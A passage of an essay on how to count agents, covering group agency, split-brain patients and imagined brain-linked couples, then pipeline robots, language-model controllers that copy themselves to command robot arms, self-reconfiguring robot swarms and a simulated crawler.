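But the need for unity lasts only as long as the task. If the inlet robot spent the afternoon clearing snow while the outlet robot held the pressure, their aims wouldn't conflict, and the computer wouldn't have to choose between them. A person can't set their body aside in this way. Korsgaard allows for such temporary unity when she says that two people who communicate can become a single agent for a given activity.

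Needing to agree is also different from agreeing. If the inlet robot could add 15 litres a second and the outlet robot could remove only 10, the pressure would rise to 55 bar. The first routine would prevail because it had the larger valve, without anything having weighed the two targets. Korsgaard makes a similar distinction between a nation and a state. People who share a territory badly need a state, but they have one only when they adopt a way to resolve conflicts and make decisions.

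This also reveals a gap in the argument from one body. A body can't move in two directions at once, but it may move in one because the stronger of two competing signals overrode the other, not because the system made a single decision.

Korsgaard's argument is also hard to apply to machines because it describes how people must regard themselves when they act, which she separates from how an observer would explain their behaviour. A pressure program probably doesn't regard itself as anything, but an engineer can still look for conflicts in it and find out what resolves them.

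### A commitment to rational unity

Carol Rovane's criterion for being one agent doesn't mention bodies. As Roelofs explains it in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, each agent has one "rational point of view", a set of thoughts, plans and decisions that includes a commitment to a project requiring many coordinated activities. Committing to this project also means committing to overall rational unity, which requires roughly that the beliefs in the set be consistent and the plans fit together.

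The agent must be committed to this unity but need not achieve it. If I believe a shop closes at five but plan to buy milk there at six, I have made a mistake that I need to correct. If I believe it closes at five and you plan to go at six, one of us may be wrong about the shop, but neither of us has reasoned badly.

An engineer could use this difference as a test. Suppose the part that controls the inlet receives a report that the refinery will close on Thursday, while the part that controls the outlet receives a report that it will stay open. A system with one rational point of view should treat the contradiction as an error, even if it doesn't affect the pressure. Two programs that merely cooperate need to resolve it only if it affects their joint plan.

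By Rovane's criterion, one agent can have several bodies if one such commitment covers the thoughts and plans in all of them. One human body can also contain several agents if it contains several separate commitments.

The criterion is hard to apply to people who keep parts of their lives apart. A manager who is ruthless at work and gentle at home, and never tries to reconcile the two, might count as two agents. An engineer could also easily mistake a consistency check for the right kind of commitment. Two rival companies could share a database that rejects contradictory pressure readings without being committed to a single set of plans. The engineer therefore has to test how the system resolves conflicts between decisions as well as between records.

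### Groups that vote

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can also be an agent with several bodies if it forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them. Forming those judgements by majority vote can produce a contradiction even when every member is consistent.

For example, three engineers might vote on whether to close the pipeline's inlet:

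| | Is the line leaking? | If it is leaking, should we close the inlet? | Should we close the inlet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority believes the line is leaking and that a leak is a reason to close the inlet, but it votes against closing it. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it also accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, gives each member equal weight and treats each proposition in the same way.

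The engineers can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third. They would then close the inlet, although two of the three think they shouldn't. List and Pettit take results like this to show that a group's judgement can't be inferred from its members' judgements on the same question. Three backup computers that vote on a pipeline's settings could have the same problem and would need a similar rule.

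One objection is that groups act only through their members. The committee can't turn a handwheel, so Ana or somebody else has to. On this view, "the committee closed the inlet" is just shorthand for what several people did.

Roelofs agrees that ordinary human groups work this way, since each member knowingly uses their own agency on the group's behalf. But the group could still be an agent, since a person also acts only through their muscles and nerves. The objector can reply that muscles and nerves are not agents, so they have no competing claim to the action. This difference affects what we can predict, because Ben can refuse to close the inlet if he becomes convinced that closing it will burst the pipe.

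To explain why the inlet closed when most members were against it, we need both the group's procedure and the members' reasons for following it. It seems reasonable to count the group as an agent for this decision, though it depends on other agents to act. Korsgaard similarly accepts agents of different sizes.

### What split-brain patients can do

Split-brain patients may be the opposite case, with several agents in one body. Surgeons cut their corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading.

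The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined some of the first split-brain patients in the 1940s and found few effects of the surgery. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, suggests that the surgeon probably hadn't cut the whole corpus callosum. Akelaitis's tests were also poorly suited to finding a division between the hemispheres.

Later researchers, including Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, found ways to give information to one hemisphere at a time. When people look straight ahead, each hemisphere receives what they see on the opposite side. Each also mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left usually controls speech. Patients shown an object on the left often said they had seen nothing, but could pick it out with the left hand. One patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why.

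In 1982, MacKay and MacKay showed Joe a digit on the left and asked him to guess it aloud. His left hand pointed up or down to signal whether he should guess higher or lower, and he eventually said the right number. Joe may have known the answer all along and used these signals to find the word for it, even though the exchange looks like a game between two agents.

More recent results are harder to interpret. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues gave patients two kinds of task, which Schechter describes in a discussion on The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*:

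| Task | Within one hemisphere | Across hemispheres |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to one picture by hand or in words | Patients could do it | Just as accurate |
| Say whether two pictures are the same | Patients could do it | No better than chance |

Pinto and colleagues concluded that surgery had divided perception but not agency, because patients could respond to a picture on either side with either hand or in words.

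A small remaining connection may also be enough to prevent a split. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports on a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of the corpus callosum intact. In tests that usually reveal a split, he performed about as well as people who hadn't had the operation. BT is only one patient, but his case suggests that the number of cut connections is a poor guide to how divided a system is.

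### Schechter's case for two agents in one body

Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient contains two agents, which she calls R and L. In The Brains Blog posts about her book, she describes R as roughly the whole patient without the left hemisphere, and L as the whole patient without the right. R and L are therefore not the hemispheres themselves, and they share most of a body and the deeper parts of the brain. Each is like a person who has had an entire hemisphere surgically removed, and we still count such people as thinkers.

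Her argument relies on a distinction between direct and indirect interaction. Seeing a hairbrush under the bed directly causes you to believe it is there. Believing it is there can also cause you to see it, but only indirectly, by leading you to look under the bed.

Schechter argues that after the surgery, most direct interaction takes place within each hemisphere, and the two hemispheres interact mostly indirectly. For example, R might see a picture of a key and select it by hand. L can then see the selection and say "key", much as L could learn something by watching another person. Because thinking depends on direct interaction, she concludes that most thinking takes place within R or within L, so the patient contains two thinkers.

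To show that R and L are also two agents, Schechter has to show that each can make decisions independently. She thinks they can, although neither can easily complete an action if the other resists.

In *Intentions and Unified Agency*, Schechter (2012) explains why two agents, R and L, could still behave like one. They share a body, and much of its coordination happens downstream of their reasons, intentions and conscious experiences. Suppose R intends to reach for a cup while L intends to reach for a pen. The lower-level systems that control movement might let only one command through, so an observer would see a single smooth reach. The gap in Korsgaard's argument is that the body could make one movement without R and L making one decision.

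Schechter still considers the whole patient a unified agent. A person's intentions normally have a special power over that person's body and no other, and R's and L's intentions both have this power over the same body. By this reasoning, R and L are two agents that are parts of a third, the patient. The condition is fairly demanding. Two people who share control of an avatar don't clearly meet it, because each also has a body of their own.

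### The objections from unified behaviour

The simplest objection to the view that split-brain patients have two minds is that they usually behave like one person. If they had two minds, we would expect to notice it outside the laboratory. Schechter replies that hardly anyone has looked. She found only one study of patients' daily lives, published in 1985, which reported behavioural oddities in all six patients. She admits that the study is too ambiguous to support her view, but it doesn't show that the patients behaved normally either.

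She also argues that two agents don't have to be in constant conflict. Conjoined twins are different people who share part of a body and often coordinate well, and team members can work towards a common payoff without becoming one agent. Split-brain patients occasionally show signs of conflict. Korsgaard mentions a man who tried to hug his wife with one arm while holding her off with the other.

Pinto and colleagues' findings are a stronger objection. If patients can respond equally well with either hand to a picture on either side, whatever selects their responses seems to have access to both hemispheres. Schechter suggests that each hemisphere might be able to control both hands and produce a few words. One hemisphere might also cue the other, for instance by shaping the hand to point while the other directs it to the target. She accepts that some motor information passes directly between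 the hemispheres, but thinks this happens at a low level and doesn't combine their intentions.

These explanations are plausible for simple responses, but would be less plausible if patients did equally well on responses that require careful planning. But anyone who thinks there is only one agent has to explain why patients can identify two pictures but can't compare them. A single agent might receive information from both hemispheres without being able to combine it.

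*Visual integration across fixation* reports on a patient, DDC, who compared shapes on opposite sides of his fixation point. His processing seemed divided when it was automatic but unified when he had to deliberate. If other patients show the same pattern, that would count against Schechter's view, because two agents should be at least as separate when they deliberate as when they process shapes automatically. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) offers another alternative, that consciousness switches between the hemispheres without dividing into two streams.

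Schechter returned to the question in her 2025 paper *Action unity of consciousness*. According to the abstract in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025), one of the two behavioural splits that first suggested divided consciousness tends to become less frequent and less severe over time. Some neuroscientists argue that consciousness must be unified because the hemispheres still share motor information. Schechter replies that this kind of unity would be very different from what people usually mean by unified consciousness. She proposes a new kind of unity that might survive split-brain surgery, and considers whether it is really a unity of consciousness.

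The dispute about patients remains open, but an engineer could test a similar case in a machine more directly. Suppose two programs share the outlet robot. One sends a command to open the valve, the other sends a command to close it, and a motor controller blocks the second command. The engineer can record both programs' commands and then remove the block. If the second program still sends the command to close, the controller only hid the conflict. If it now sends the command to open, the programs may have resolved the conflict themselves, but the engineer would need to check that nothing else caused the change.

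### Several bodies that think as "we"

Roelofs describes the opposite mismatch, in which several agents act together so closely that none needs to know which of them it is. The main example, adapted from Rovane, is a couple called Alfie and Bettie who live about a century from now. Implants connect their brains, and the two think about what "we" should do without thinking about themselves as individuals.

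This raises practical problems. Suppose Alfie's trousers catch fire, and Bettie concludes, "We should take them off." She can't decide to warn Alfie, because she doesn't keep track of whether she is Alfie or Bettie. So her conclusion has to move Alfie's hands as directly as it would move her own.

Roelofs calls this relation motor vulnerability and argues that agents like these need three others as well:

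| Relation | What it requires | What it might mean on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vulnerability | Each agent can move the other's body without first working out how to get the other to move | Either robot's program can turn either handwheel |
| Cognitive vulnerability | Each can directly revise the other's beliefs, as long as the other remains satisfied with the reasons | Either program can correct the other's estimate of the pressure |
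| Evidential unity | Each is automatically aware of the gist of the other's evidence | Both programs receive the relevant readings |
| Moral unity | Both have the same ultimate reasons for action | Both programs count costs and benefits at either valve equally |

If the pipeline programs had these relations, either could conclude that the outlet valve should close by a quarter-turn and issue the command without knowing which robot it was running in.

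Motor and cognitive vulnerability go further than ordinary persuasion. To influence someone, a person normally has to speak, gesture or do something else the other can perceive. Roelofs sees no reason in principle why implants couldn't bypass this step, since electrical stimulation of the brain can already cause a movement and brain activity can control an artificial limb.

Moral unity may be harder to achieve. If each person has special reasons to look after themselves, Alfie has to know whether a benefit will go to him or to Bettie. Roelofs suggests that this could stop mattering if they had a very close relationship and agreed to give up certain protections against each other. It would never matter if everyone had the same reason to promote everyone's happiness, as classical utilitarians believe.

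Once all four relations hold, Rovane would say that Alfie and Bettie share one rational point of view and so are one agent with two bodies. Roelofs agrees that they form one agent but argues that each may still be an agent too. The connections within each brain could be faster and more reliable than those between the two brains. If Alfie values speed and Bettie values certainty, he might jump to a mistaken conclusion that she then corrects. They might even try to move the same arm in different directions. Treating them as two agents within a larger one would make such conflict easier to explain.

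Rovane could reply that there is no point in counting Alfie and Bettie separately if we want to talk to them, because both hear whatever we say and both contribute to the answer. Roelofs accepts that one purpose of counting agents is to talk to them, but says that another is to explain their behaviour. This seems right, and we can use the speed of the connections to decide when the smaller agents are worth counting. If the implants worked as well as the connections within each brain, we would have less reason to describe Alfie and Bettie as separate agents.

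Roelofs also suggests that split-brain patients might be a natural example of these relations. The hemispheres share a body and appear to exchange many cues without either recognising the other as a separate agent. If so, the lack of any feeling of being two is weak evidence that there is only one agent. Roelofs also argues that we can't rule out smaller agents within ordinary people, but doesn't claim that they exist.

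### What a body can tell us

The two mismatches lead to opposite mistakes if we count bodies:

| | One body with divided control | Several bodies with shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Example in people | A split-brain patient, if Schechter is right | Alfie and Bettie |
| Example on the pipeline | Two programs in one robot | One program that controls both robots |
| Where conflicts appear | In movements that one program blocks or resists | In a shared result, even if each robot moves smoothly |
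| How to look for a division | Give each program different information | Delay or interrupt the link between the robots |
| Likely mistake when counting bodies | Too few agents | Too many agents |

If Schechter is right about split-brain patients, having one body isn't enough to make a system one agent. Even if she is wrong, we can build a robot with two independent programs and a motor controller that chooses between their commands. Smooth movement therefore doesn't prove that a system is one agent, although two agents that share a body have a strong reason to coordinate.

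The other mismatch shows that an agent can have more than one body in the ordinary sense. Alfie and Bettie are imaginary, but a program really can control two robots. If we define a body by what an agent has learned to control, the two robots could count as one body in two places. That would restore the match between agents and bodies, but we would have to identify the agent before we could count its bodies.

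The number of bodies is still a sensible first guess at the number of agents, because bodies are easy to see and sharing one often exposes conflicts. But giving two conflicting programs separate robots would only stop them competing for the same arm. If one were still set to bring the pressure to 45 bar and the other to 55, each would keep undoing the other's changes.

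## Counting agents when control is lost, divided or merged

The connections in a distributed system can change during a task. A radio link can fail, a program can copy itself, and two groups of robots can start following one leader. To count agents across such a change, we need a rule for deciding whether a controller is a new agent or the old one in a different place.

### Three ways to count

The simplest rule is to count active controllers, meaning the parts that are choosing actions for the task at a given moment and whose choices reach an actuator. This number can change within seconds and can be zero.

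Another rule is to count lineages. Two controllers belong to the same lineage if they took their goal and memories from one earlier controller and still pursue that goal. Making a copy doesn't add a lineage, but a copy that adopts a different goal starts a new one. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar principle for AI systems. They suggest looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but point out that copying makes this hard to apply. A copy may include only a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or also its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies each keep a different part of the original's psychology, it is unclear which of them is the original.

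The task rule starts from an outcome, such as "the pressure stayed at 50 bar from ten until eleven". If the parts that produced the outcome were following one plan to achieve it, they count as one agent, whichever of them was active at the time. If nothing was aiming at the outcome, the rule attributes it to no agent.

Some definitions mix these rules. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theory of how populations of AI systems grow, counts active systems instead of machines or processes, so restarting a system or moving it to another computer doesn't add to the count. It treats a controller and its internal subagents as one unit "when they act as one system". That is sensible for a population count, but it leaves open how to tell whether a controller and its subagents are acting as one system.

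### A link that fails for ten minutes

Suppose the pipeline's radio link fails at 10:00 and returns at 10:10. Before the failure, the computer was choosing every turn of both handwheels. What happens after it depends on the instructions the computer has stored in the robots.

If the instruction is to leave the wheels alone, nothing actively controls the pressure. It stays at 50 bar only if undisturbed, and a leak of 10 litres a second would lower it by 6 bar before the link came back.

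The instruction could instead be to follow the local gauge, with the inlet robot supplying 60% of any correction and the outlet robot 40%. Both robots then choose turns based on what they sense, so there are two active controllers. There is still one lineage, because both have the computer's goal. The task rule also gives one agent, because the robots' corrections are shares of a single plan. This is supervisory control with the supervisor temporarily out of reach.

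The robots count as one agent here because the computer can revise the plan at 10:10, so the length of the gap matters. Ten minutes is short if the refinery changes its order once a day, but after a month without contact the robots might be following a plan that suits nobody.

Now suppose the robots change their goals during the gap. At 10:02, the inlet robot finds a crack beside its valve and lowers its target to 45 bar. At the same time, the refinery asks the outlet robot for more pressure, and the robot raises its target to 55. The inlet robot cuts the inflow to lower the pressure, while the outlet robot cuts the outflow to raise it, so their effects on the pressure cancel out, like those of the two conflicting routines in the computer. If each robot cuts its flow by 10 litres a second every minute, the pressure stays at 50 bar, but the flow through the line falls from 200 litres a second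 to 120 by the time the link returns.

An engineer looking only at the pressure log would see perfect control, although neither robot was trying to achieve it.

| Situation | Active controllers | Lineages | Agents credited with holding 50 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The link is down, and the robots leave their wheels alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The link is down, and the robots follow the shared plan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
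| The link is down, and the robots have chosen new targets | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The link is back, and the computer restores the old target | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row has three lineages because the computer still has its 50 bar target, even though it can't act on it. The last row would be different if the robots refused to return to the old target, because there would still be two active controllers even with the link working.

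Changing a target doesn't always start a new lineage. If the stored plan sets a target of 45 bar for any robot that finds a crack, the inlet robot was still following the plan. One way to check is to give the computer the same information and see whether it makes the same change. The lineage rule is harder to apply if the computer learns of the crack at 10:10 and adopts 45 bar for the whole line, because the resulting controller has most of its memories from the computer and its goal from the inlet robot.

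### A controller that copies itself

*RoboTeam* provides a simulated case of divided control. Language models controlled between 4 and 16 robot arms using camera images, and the simulation kept running while the models computed their responses. The 36 tasks were of four types: delivering items to boards, building a picture from coloured cubes, passing long timbers from arm to arm, and turning sprung knobs to find a hidden code.

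The researchers compared four ways of organising control. They ran all four with the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The agent counts below come from the first hour of one example run with eight arms, and the other figures cover all 36 tasks. (Tokens are the small units in which a model reads its input.)

| Arrangement | Who commands the arms | Agents at one time | Agents over the hour | Tasks completed | Total time | Input tokens |
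|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent commands every arm | 1 | 1 | 27 | 407 hours | 17 billion |
| Hierarchical | One worker per arm, under a controller | 9 | 9 | 29 | 204 hours | 52 billion |
| Decentralised | One worker per arm, with no controller | 8 | 8 | 29 | 199 hours | 45 billion |
| Adaptive | A controller that lends arms to copies of itself | 1–4 | 16 | 28 | 258 hours | 27 billion |

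Each arrangement attempted each task once, and repeated runs of the hardest tasks differed by one or two completions, so the difference between 27 and 29 means little. The arrangements differed much more in time. With the biggest teams, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and the hierarchical arrangement 5.5 hours. The extra agents saved time but had to read far more, partly because they sent each other so many messages.

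In the adaptive arrangement, the controller starts with command of every arm. When it can share some of the work, it copies itself and hands some arms to the copy, called a delegate. The delegate starts with the controller's full history and is told that its new role replaces the old one and that it should not repeat plans already under way. Only one agent can command an arm at a time. In one example, the controller lent two arms to a delegate to place a yellow cube in a socket. The delegate ordered 24 robot actions and exchanged three messages with the controller. After 7.8 minutes it returned the arms with a short report, and its session ended.

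The same arrangement can lead to very different numbers of agents. The model gpt-6.1-sol delegated 13 times in the median task. Opus-5.5 did not delegate at all in 20 of the 36 tasks, and it still completed 27 of the 36.

### From one controller to three and back

The following timeline simplifies such a run. The controller has eight arms and has to deliver 24 items. It lends two arms to each of two delegates and keeps working with the other four.

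| Time | What happens | Active controllers | Lineages | Agents credited with all 24 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The controller works with eight arms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9:10 | It creates a delegate for a yellow cube | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9:12 | It creates another for a blue cube | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9:18 | The yellow-cube delegate returns its arms and ends | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9:20 | The blue-cube delegate does the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |

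The number of active controllers depends on whether we count at one moment or over a period. The *RoboTeam* run had 16 agents over the hour but never more than 4 at once, so it would be misleading to describe them as a team of 16.

Anyone who counts one lineage throughout is assuming that delivering the yellow cube is part of the controller's goal and hasn't replaced it. An engineer could test this by having the controller cancel the delivery at 9:15. The delegate is still serving the larger goal if it stops, but has a goal of its own if it still tries to place the cube. By the AEROS criterion, a delegate probably isn't an agent, because it has no lasting identity.

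A stricter version of the lineage rule would also require shared memory. It would give three lineages at 9:12, because each copy starts to have experiences that the others lack. The return to one controller then isn't really a merger, because the controller gets its arms back and reads a report but doesn't gain the delegate's detailed memory of those minutes. Some of what delegates learn does survive in a shared file of notes, where they wrote 69% of the entries. This version seems too strict for ordinary purposes, since a person also forgets most of the details of an afternoon's work. It might matter if we needed to know why a delegate dropped a cube and the only copy that remembered it had ended.

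The task rule gives a different agent for each task. For all 24 deliveries, the agent is the whole group. For the yellow cube alone, the agent could be just the delegate, which planned the move and carried it out.

### When the controller itself fails

In the *RoboTeam* example, the original controller survives the division. Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They built robotic units that can grip each other to form a larger robot. The units form a tree and communicate by Wi-Fi, and the unit at the root, called the brain unit, makes the decisions for all of them. Each unit stores a description of itself and of the units further along its branch, so a branch that detaches already has the information it needs to control itself. When two robots join, the brain unit of the robot that attaches gives up its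 authority to the other brain unit.

In one experiment, eight units formed a Y-shaped robot, and the researchers made its brain unit fail. A working brain unit sends out a regular heartbeat signal. When the signal stopped, the three units attached to the brain let go, and each became the brain of a separate robot. The three robots then merged into one, with a shape as close as possible to the original.

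The number of active controllers went from one to zero, then to three, and back to one. Under the lineage rule, there was plausibly one agent throughout, because the units ran the same program towards the same shape. But none of the three new brains had the old brain's description of the whole body. Someone who thinks an agent can't survive losing its central memory would say that the first agent ended and a similar one took its place.

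A timing setting also affected the count. Units further down a branch waited longer before reacting to a missing heartbeat, which gave the unit above them time to take over as brain. Without this delay, a single fault could have split the robot into more pieces.

Merging has a cost, since a message takes 100 milliseconds to pass between neighbouring units. If the furthest unit is five steps from the brain, a signal has to travel there and back, so the robot may take up to

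2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1 second

to react. The merged robot is otherwise well coordinated. When the researchers held a green light near ten separate units, the three within range each pointed at it by lighting their nearest lamps. After all ten had merged, the robot lit only the lamps closest to the light, on whichever unit they happened to be. It is tempting to count agents by counting pointers, but ten separate programs could produce the same display by exchanging distances and letting only the nearest one respond.

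### Swarms that choose their own leaders

The units in that study were physically joined. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to flying and wheeled robots connected only by signals. Every robot starts as the brain of a one-robot system. When two systems meet, they can agree to merge, and one brain gives up its role. Sensor information then passes up the hierarchy and instructions pass down, although each robot communicates only with its neighbours.

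Leadership can also change when nothing has failed. In one mission, the robots reached a wall with two openings. Those that sensed an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. In another, a group sent out a rescue team with its own brain. The team found a missing robot, led it back and merged with the group that stayed behind. Counting active brains would give two agents while the team was away, but the search had a single purpose throughout.

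Zhu and colleagues also cut off all communication in a simulated swarm of 65 robots for up to 30 seconds. In 50 trials at each duration, the swarm always re-formed its hierarchy and continued the mission, leaving behind at most three robots. The design recovers well, but we can't use these trials to decide whether to describe the gap as one agent with its parts out of touch or as many agents that later reunited, since the mission would succeed on either description.

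The brain doesn't always control every robot in such a swarm, even when the links work. A wheeled robot told to go straight may steer around a small obstacle by itself. The number of active controllers therefore depends on how large a decision must be for whoever makes it to count as a controller.

Later work makes these hierarchies harder to break and easier to reprogram. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) studies ways to maintain backup paths to the leader when links keep dropping out. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), the brain robot sends a language model an estimate of the whole swarm's layout and surroundings. The model writes new code, and all the robots update their programs. Revising the rules for all its parts together is good evidence that the system is one agent.

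Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, start from the opposite end, with robots that follow a central planner and switch to local coordination only when central control becomes too costly. They compare two costs for each robot or region:

J_C = E_C + w·S

J_D = E_D + γΦ

The cost of central control, J_C, is the normal running cost E_C plus a penalty, weighted by w, for stresses S such as a crowded radio channel. The cost of local control, J_D, is what the robots lose by using local rules, E_D, plus the weighted cost of reconciling their records afterwards, γΦ. If J_C rises to 16 while J_D is 14, the difference exceeds a switching margin of 1, so the robots switch to local control. They switch back only when J_C falls below J_D by a separate margin. The two margins stop the robots from switching back and forth whenever the costs are nearly equal.

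Because each region switches separately, a planner might keep control of 45 robots while 5 in a crowded corner decide for themselves. That makes six active controllers, but if the planner approved the switching rule and will resume control of the 5, there is one lineage. Zhou and Hunt note that comparing costs doesn't settle who compares them. After a link failure, the planner can't be the only one doing so, and the robots need some ability to decide for themselves that the planner is no longer in charge.

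### One body with different numbers of controllers

In all these cases, the body or the task changes along with the control. In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) kept the body fixed. They simulated a crawler made of a row of suckers connected by springs. A wave of contraction runs along it automatically, and the only choice is which suckers stick to the ground at each moment. The controllers learn by trial and error, with the crawler's speed as a shared reward.

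The researchers divided the same 12 suckers between different numbers of controllers. With a single control centre, the crawler was about 17% faster than when each sucker learned separately. It was about 30% faster than in a "hive" version, in which every sucker still acted separately but all of them learned one common rule. Two control centres did almost as well as one, and learning was far easier for them. A table of every combination of spring states and sucker actions has

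2¹¹ × 2¹² ≈ 8.4 million entries

for one centre, but only 2⁵ × 2⁶ = 2,048 for each of two.

Central control also made the crawler more robust. When one randomly chosen sucker at a time acted erratically, the centralised crawlers lost less than 10% of their speed and the distributed ones lost about 20%. When the failure was always in the head, the part that mattered most, the fully distributed crawler lost about 60% and the one with two centres lost less than 20%.

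These figures are useful to anyone designing a crawler, although the model is very simple and assumes that a control centre can respond instantly. They don't show how many agents a crawler contains. Gagliardi and Seminara chose the number of controllers before measuring the speed, and we can't infer that number from their results. Crawlers with one and two control centres are almost equally fast. The hive version is slower than the one whose 12 suckers have separate rules, even though its single learned rule might make it seem more unified.

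*RoboTeam* has the same problem, since one agent completed about as many tasks as nine agents did. Vision was the main limit in both cases. When a single agent received the objects' exact positions instead of images, it completed all 36 tasks. An engineer who saw that improvement without knowing its cause might have attributed it to better organisation and a smaller loss from unshared information.

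Intervening would be a better way to find out how the crawler is organised. The researcher could keep the springs next to one sucker unchanged and alter a spring at the other end of the body. If the sucker responds differently, it is using information from distant parts of the body, as suckers under one control centre do. To distinguish the hive from 12 separate learners, the researcher could train one sucker to respond in a new way and see whether the others change too.
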